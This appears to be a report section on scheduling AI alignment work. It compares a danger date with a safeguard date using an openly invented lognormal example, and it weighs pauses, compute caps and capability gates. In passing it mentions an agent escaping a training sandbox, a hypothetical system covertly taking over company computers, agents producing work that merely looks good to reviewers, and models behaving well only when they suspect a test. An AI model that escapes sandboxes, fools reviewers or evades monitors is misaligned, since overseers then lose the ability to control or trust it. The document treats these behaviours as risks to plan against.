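Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without them, nobody can calculate how late AI products usually are. To fix this, researchers would have to record each product when its maker first announces a date, with the following details:

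- the date of the announcement, the promised date, and whether it was a forecast, a target or a commitment
- which event the promise refers to, such as a launch with supervision or unattended service, and the failure rate that would count as success
- the product's score on each of the five features, from judges who don't know the outcome
- the result, including cancellation, later changes to the promise, and failures after launch.

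Definitions have to stay fixed because small changes can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both describe machines replacing human work, but recording them as the same milestone would create a 69-year disagreement that came mostly from the wording.

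The reference class also has to include cancelled products. Suppose ten companies each promise dependable service in 12 months. After three years, four have succeeded, in 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. Three have given up and three are still trying. The successful companies took 21 months on average, an overrun ratio of 1.75. But fewer than half of the ten have succeeded after 36 months, so the median ratio for all ten is above 3. Large project databases are also incomplete. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which covers 23 types of project, warns that the projects missing from its data may have performed worse than those in it.

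A modest dataset would be enough to test the sorting by features. If 60% of products whose work is easy to check arrive on time and only 30% of the others do, researchers would need about 40 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dozens of companies have held California permits to test self-driving cars, so that industry could supply most of the hard-to-check group. Researchers could take the promised dates from archived press releases.

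## How should the schedule for alignment work be adjusted?

Planners should separately estimate when AI will become dangerous enough to need strong safeguards and when those safeguards will be dependable. Applying the same overrun factor to both estimates doesn't show which date will come first. Even a well-corrected schedule usually leaves a large chance that the safeguards will be late, so planners also need a way to delay capability work until the safeguards are ready.

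### Danger can come from occasional success

The danger date is the day an AI system can first cause harm severe enough to need strong safeguards. The safeguard date is the day those safeguards work dependably. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three relevant abilities. Safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, moves the safeguard date earlier. Capability restraint, the ability to hold development back, delays the danger date. Risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, lets planners roughly estimate both dates.

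An AI system can be dangerous even if it fails nearly all the time. Suppose a criminal group has an AI agent that breaks into one in 50 of the hospital networks it attacks. Nobody would buy a product with a 2% success rate, but if the group attacked 1,000 hospitals, it would get into about 20. The hospitals' defences would have worked 98% of the time, which is not nearly good enough. Attackers can start soon after the agent first succeeds, while defenders still have to do all the work of getting their defences from mostly effective to dependable.

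Some dangers arise only if an AI system is reliable. A system that tried to take over a company's computers in secret might have to complete hundreds of steps, any of which could expose it. For each danger, planners should therefore ask how many attempts are possible and what consequences a failure would have for the attacker.

The overrun factor applies to the date when safeguards are expected to be ready, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy). Outsiders usually forecast the date when AI systems will become dangerous, so that date needs to be moved later only if it rests on a developer's own promise.

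### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the danger date and the safeguard date each have a median of four years from now and a log standard deviation of 0.5, so each has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2.4 and 6.6 years from now. These inputs are invented. The table shows the chance that the safeguards come first.

| Assumption | Median danger date | Median safeguard date | Chance that safeguards come first |
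|---|---|---|---|
| No overrun | 4 years | 4 years | 50% |
| Safeguards take 1.5 times as long | 4 years | 6 years | 28% |
| Safeguards take twice as long | 4 years | 8 years | 16% |
| Both take 1.5 times as long | 6 years | 6 years | 50% |
| Safeguards take 1.5 times as long, and the log dates have a correlation of 0.8 | 4 years | 6 years | 10% |

In every row except the last, the two dates are independent. The calculation has three steps:

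1. Take the natural logarithm of each date, which turns both distributions into bell curves.
2. Subtract the log danger date from the log safeguard date. The difference is also a bell curve, centred on ln(k), where k is the median safeguard date divided by the median danger date.
3. Find how much of that curve lies below zero, where the safeguards come first.

In one formula,

chance that safeguards come first = Φ(−ln(k) ÷ (s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))))

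Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, s is the log standard deviation and ρ is the correlation. When k is 1.5 and the dates are independent, the curve is centred 0.57 standard deviations above zero, so 28% of it lies below zero.

With no overrun, the date the safeguards are ready and the date dangerous AI arrives have the same distribution, so even a planner with unbiased estimates has only an even chance of being ready in time. If safeguards typically take 1.5 times as long as planned, they can still come first, because the work may go unusually well or dangerous AI may arrive unusually late. This is less likely if they typically take twice as long.

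The chance that the safeguards come first falls to 28% if only they are late. It stays at 50% if both dates are stretched equally, because their order never changes. Someone who believes that everything in AI takes longer than people expect will therefore add two years to both medians and see no reason to worry.

The two dates are correlated because some events, such as a breakthrough that speeds up all AI research or a financial crash that slows it down, move both in the same direction. This makes the gap between them less likely to change much by chance. The safeguards are two years behind at the median, so they will be ready first only if that gap closes, and a correlation of 0.8 makes that rare. If they were ahead at the median, the same correlation would make them more likely to stay ahead.

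More uncertainty has the opposite effect. With a log standard deviation of 1.0 and independent dates, the chance after a 1.5-fold overrun is 39% instead of 28%. This increase isn't reassuring, because it comes only from knowing less about both dates.

A factor of 1.5 is larger than the typical delay on IT projects, which the IT record suggests is a factor of 1.25 to 1.4. The chance is 38% with a factor of 1.25 and 32% with a factor of 1.4.

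The formula can also show how early the work would have to finish. To have a 90% chance of being ready before a danger date with a median of four years, independent safeguards need a median completion time of 1.6 years. If they take 1.5 times as long as planned, they have to be scheduled for completion in about 13 months. Few teams could honestly promise that for safeguards they currently expect to take four years.

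### How far can the work be compressed?

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, because each result determines the next question, while other research can be done by many people in parallel. He warned that work which speeds up capabilities as well as alignment can do more harm than good, because it leaves less time for the sequential research.

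Suppose a team needs eight rounds of research, each with seven months of experiments and two months of checking. The programme takes six years. With ten times as many researchers, the team can run far more experiments in each round, but it finishes sooner only if the rounds become shorter or the extra experiments make some of them unnecessary.

AI systems may well make the rounds shorter. If they cut the experiments from seven months to one, the programme takes two years instead of six. Chen and colleagues' agents, which improved alignment training methods in 30-minute runs, already work this way on small problems. AI may also weaken Soares's argument, because a system that reasons faster than people do can work through a long chain of insights in less time. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture this way.

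Alignment research has no equivalent of the computer checker that confirmed the proof. In the example, checking takes two months in each of the eight rounds, or 16 months in total, however fast the experiments become. The team could skip the checks, but if the second round's result was wrong, the next six rounds might be worthless.

Checking also becomes harder when AI produces more ideas than people can examine. Suppose agents propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 50 work. A test that accepts all 50 and rejects 95% of the others would also accept about 48 that don't work, so nearly half of the accepted methods would be bad. A second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the bad ones to two or three. But if the agents had learned to produce work that looks good to reviewers, the same bad methods might pass both tests.

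Much of the disagreement about how long alignment will take comes from disagreement about how much AI can help with it. In the second of two essays on pacing (deliberately slowing AI development), Amodei wrote of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that high confidence in aligning superintelligence is only a year or two away, even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

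Lifland's doubt is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has shown how much faster AI makes alignment research as a whole. Planners can include AI's help in a schedule if they treat it as an assumption with its own date, because an automated alignment researcher is itself an AI product that has to become dependable before anyone can rely on its conclusions.

Relying on AI also makes correlated dates, as in the last row of the table, more plausible than independent ones, because the systems that could do the most alignment work are likely to arrive close to the danger date. The correlation helps only if AI speeds up the work enough to put the safeguards' median date before that of the danger. If AI reduced the safeguards' median to 3.2 years, they would come first 76% of the time with a correlation of 0.8, compared with 62% if the dates were independent. If the median stayed at six years, the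 chance would be the 10% in the table.

### Reasons not to lengthen the schedule

The team's estimate may already allow for delay. If its engineers thought the safeguards would take 2.7 years and reported four years to be safe, they applied a factor of about 1.5. A planner who multiplies by 1.5 again gets six years and reports a 28% chance, when the correct figure based on the engineers' estimate is 50%. This can easily happen, as the example of the Norwegian software company whose staff recorded two kinds of estimate under the same name shows.

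Planners can count the same delay twice even if nobody padded the estimate. If their four-year figure comes from how long earlier safeguards took, it already includes the usual overruns. They would also count the delay twice if they widened the range of possible dates to allow for overruns and then moved the median as well.

The evidence for any particular multiplier is also weak. Only a handful of safety goals with target dates can be scored, some were met on time, and no reference class fits alignment research well. A planner who uses 1.5 should treat it as a guess and check whether the decision would change at 1.2 or 2.

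Another objection is that safeguards only have to be good enough for the next model. A company doesn't need to know how to align superintelligence before it releases a slightly better coding assistant. Anthropic had its stronger safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 without solving alignment in general. On this view, planners should replace the single date for alignment with a series of nearer dates, which they can estimate more accurately.

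This objection is right about current models, and shorter projects are easier to plan. But a company has to succeed many times in a row. If it has a 95% chance of being ready for each new model, and the outcomes are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of being ready for all of the next ten. It also has less time for each model if releases become more frequent. Methods that work on one model may fail on the next, as the recent decline in people's ability to monitor AI reasoning suggests. The approach is therefore safe only if a company will delay a model when its safeguards aren't ready.

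Longer schedules also have drawbacks. People given more time often use it, as the students with the one-hour assignment did. A long delay also postpones the benefits of AI and could let a hostile country build powerful systems first, a risk that even advocates of slowing down acknowledge. These are good reasons to avoid adding years without evidence, but the safeguards will still take as long to be ready.

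### Starting early, waiting and restricting use

Starting two years earlier brings a team's safeguard date forward by two years, which in the example with a 1.5-fold overrun would raise the chance of being ready from 28% to about 51%. A company can do this by beginning work now that it would otherwise have left until the problem appeared in a model. Research whose steps must be done in order should come first, because extra staff and computing power can't easily make up for a late start. Some work has to wait, since researchers can't study the faults of a model that doesn't exist yet.

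Reserve time delays the danger date. It resembles the £200 million the city held back for its tram, except that the reserve is a pause that a company or government can call on. The table shows what some proposals might achieve, using delays estimated by the AI Futures Project's forecasters. The last column applies those delays to the invented example, again assuming a 1.5-fold overrun and independent dates.

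| Proposal | Estimated delay | Chance that safeguards come first |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 28% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2–3 days | 28% |
| 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors | About 4 weeks | 29% |
| The same wait, but for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | About 32% |
| Cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year | About 40% |

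The estimates for the waiting periods and the delayed pretraining run are Lifland's. For the waiting periods, Lifland estimates the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, assuming that companies keep applying the rule while AI speeds up its own development. The delay to AI that fully automates AI research would be shorter, about two months for the 60–90-day wait. Amodei has proposed making that wait law and has committed Anthropic to trying the 14-day version.

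A six-week delay to one pretraining run has little effect because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a much larger estimate would not noticeably change the chance. A company that announces a pause should therefore say which activities will stop.

The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The paper proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors verify the figures, and companies then move much of that power away from capability research. In its illustration, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The cap could therefore affect both dates, which would raise the chance above the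 40% in the table. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably not enough, and want governments to use that year to agree on a more durable policy.

Restricting how a model is used can reduce danger before its safeguards are fully dependable. A company can release the model only to vetted customers, block its access to payment systems or require a person to approve risky actions. This is often the quickest response, but it doesn't help if someone steals the model or if the danger comes from the company's own use of it.

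### Evidence instead of a date

A company can also delay the next step until it has evidence that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models with certain dangerous capabilities until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Such a commitment doesn't get safeguards built sooner, but if the company keeps it, late safeguards delay the product instead of leaving people unprotected.

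On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

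The proposal has the right structure for the two-date problem because it ties the next increase in capability to the state of the safeguards. But Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles those points, a planner can't rely on the proposal to delay more capable systems when safeguards fall behind.

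OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause did real harm to its competitive position. The same month, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The pause is evidence that a company will stop work even when stopping hurts it competitively, but it came after an accident, and a gate should stop the work before one happens.

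#### What should the limit measure?

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. Lower scores mean better predictions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding advances in AI, and published OpenAI's scores so that developers could start to compare theirs.

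Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores as well and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy for companies to game, and would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

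These drawbacks are related. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. The proposed measure covers only pretraining. If every company agreed to stop at a perplexity of 5, a company that had reached 5 could spend all its money on reinforcement learning, and its models would become more capable while their score stayed the same.

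Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based only on perplexity, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan himself describes as a set of common limits based on loss "and other measurements". A sensible limit would also cover what finished models can do, and would apply as soon as any measure reached its threshold.

Even a perfect measure of capability would cover only the danger date. The gate also needs a measure of whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how companies allocate computing power. The oversight measure comes closest to what the gate needs, but good oversight of well-behaved agents doesn't prove that people would catch an agent trying to evade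 it. Tests alone also can't establish that a very rare disaster is rare enough.

#### The case for slowing down before the gate

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on gates that require a company to stop development if it can't convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

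He also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. A bad gate could be worse than none, because dangerous work would continue with official approval. A gate on deployment would also not address theft of a company's models or methods, and could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal danger.

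The two-date example supports his concern about late braking. With a 1.5-fold overrun and independent dates, the safeguards are late 72% of the time. When they are late, the gate has to stay closed for about four years on average, and closing it for one year is enough in only about one case in six. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. A company or government that feared losing this lead would be under great pressure to open the gate early.

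Westover would start slowing down now. His options include a cap on computing power for AI research and a ban on using models less than six months old for that research. Such rules don't require anyone to prove that a particular model is safe, and by accepting them now, a company shows other companies and countries that it is serious. However, a cap chosen in advance may be too strict or too loose, and someone still has to decide when to lift it.

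Gates and early slowing therefore work better together than alone. A cap or waiting period gives researchers extra time to learn to judge the evidence, and the gate keeps the end of that period from becoming another arbitrary deadline. Lifland has doubts about the science of risk assessment, but he supports giving governments the power to block dangerous training and releases because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work. For dangers that cross borders, neither measure will last long without some international agreement.

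### A procedure for planners

A team that has to set a date for alignment work could proceed as follows:

1. Name one danger, and write down what an AI system would have to do to cause it, how often it would have to succeed and how many attempts it could make.
2. Estimate the danger date from recent trends, as a range. Don't add an overrun factor unless the estimate rests on a developer's promise.
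3. Define dependable safeguards for that danger, including the acceptable failure rate and the attacks they must withstand. Ask the people doing the work for their most likely date and for any padding they have added.
4. Remove the padding and apply one overrun factor, from the most comparable projects available. For ordinary delays, 1.25 to 1.4 is a reasonable start. Use a larger factor, or a much wider range, if the work depends on a discovery that nobody has made.
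5. Calculate the chance that the safeguards come first, with independent dates and again with a correlation of 0.8. Repeat it without any help from AI.
6. If the chance is too low, start the sequential research now, restrict how the company uses its models and arrange reserve time. Decide in advance who can call on the reserve.
7. Set a gate that requires evidence about the safeguards, and give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from opening it.

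The team should repeat this for every major model, because the danger and the safeguards can both change. Some kinds of evidence should change the estimates more than others:

- The danger date should move earlier if agents begin to succeed at a dangerous task even occasionally, or if AI does a growing share of AI research and progress speeds up as a result.
- The safeguard date should move later if attackers who study a defence can still break it, if monitors miss more of what models do, or if good behaviour disappears when models no longer suspect a test.
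- The safeguard date should move earlier if alignment methods work in situations they weren't designed for and researchers at other organisations get the same results. It should also move earlier if alignment research done by AI survives independent checks.
- The overrun factor should move towards 1 if teams set precise safety goals in advance and meet them on time.

Planners can test a long-range forecast early by working out what should happen first. In late 2025, a Redwood Research post did this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, which it gave about a 6% chance. For the prediction to come true, by September 2026 AI would have to make research engineers about five times as fast and complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months.

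The results so far conflict. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, so they were far from completing most tasks that take months. But Cotra's rough estimate of four to ten times as much research work at Anthropic may satisfy the condition on speed. Someone could therefore cite her figure to support an early danger date or OpenAI's to support a late one. To prevent this, planners should write down which measure will change their date, and by how much, before more results come in.
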